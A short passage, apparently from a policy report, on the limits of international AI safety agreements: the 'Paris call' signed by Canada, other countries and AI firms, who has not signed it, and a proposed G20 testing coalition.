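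International agreement is still limited. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that in November Canada and five other countries joined ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, in a "Paris call" for common technical standards and some independent testing. The US, China, Google and Meta have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the pledge. Britain's planned G20 agreement may not solve these problems, since The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes it as a regulatory "coalition of the willing". If China stayed out, its developers would have little reason to submit their models for testing unless customers in the member countries refused to use untested ones.
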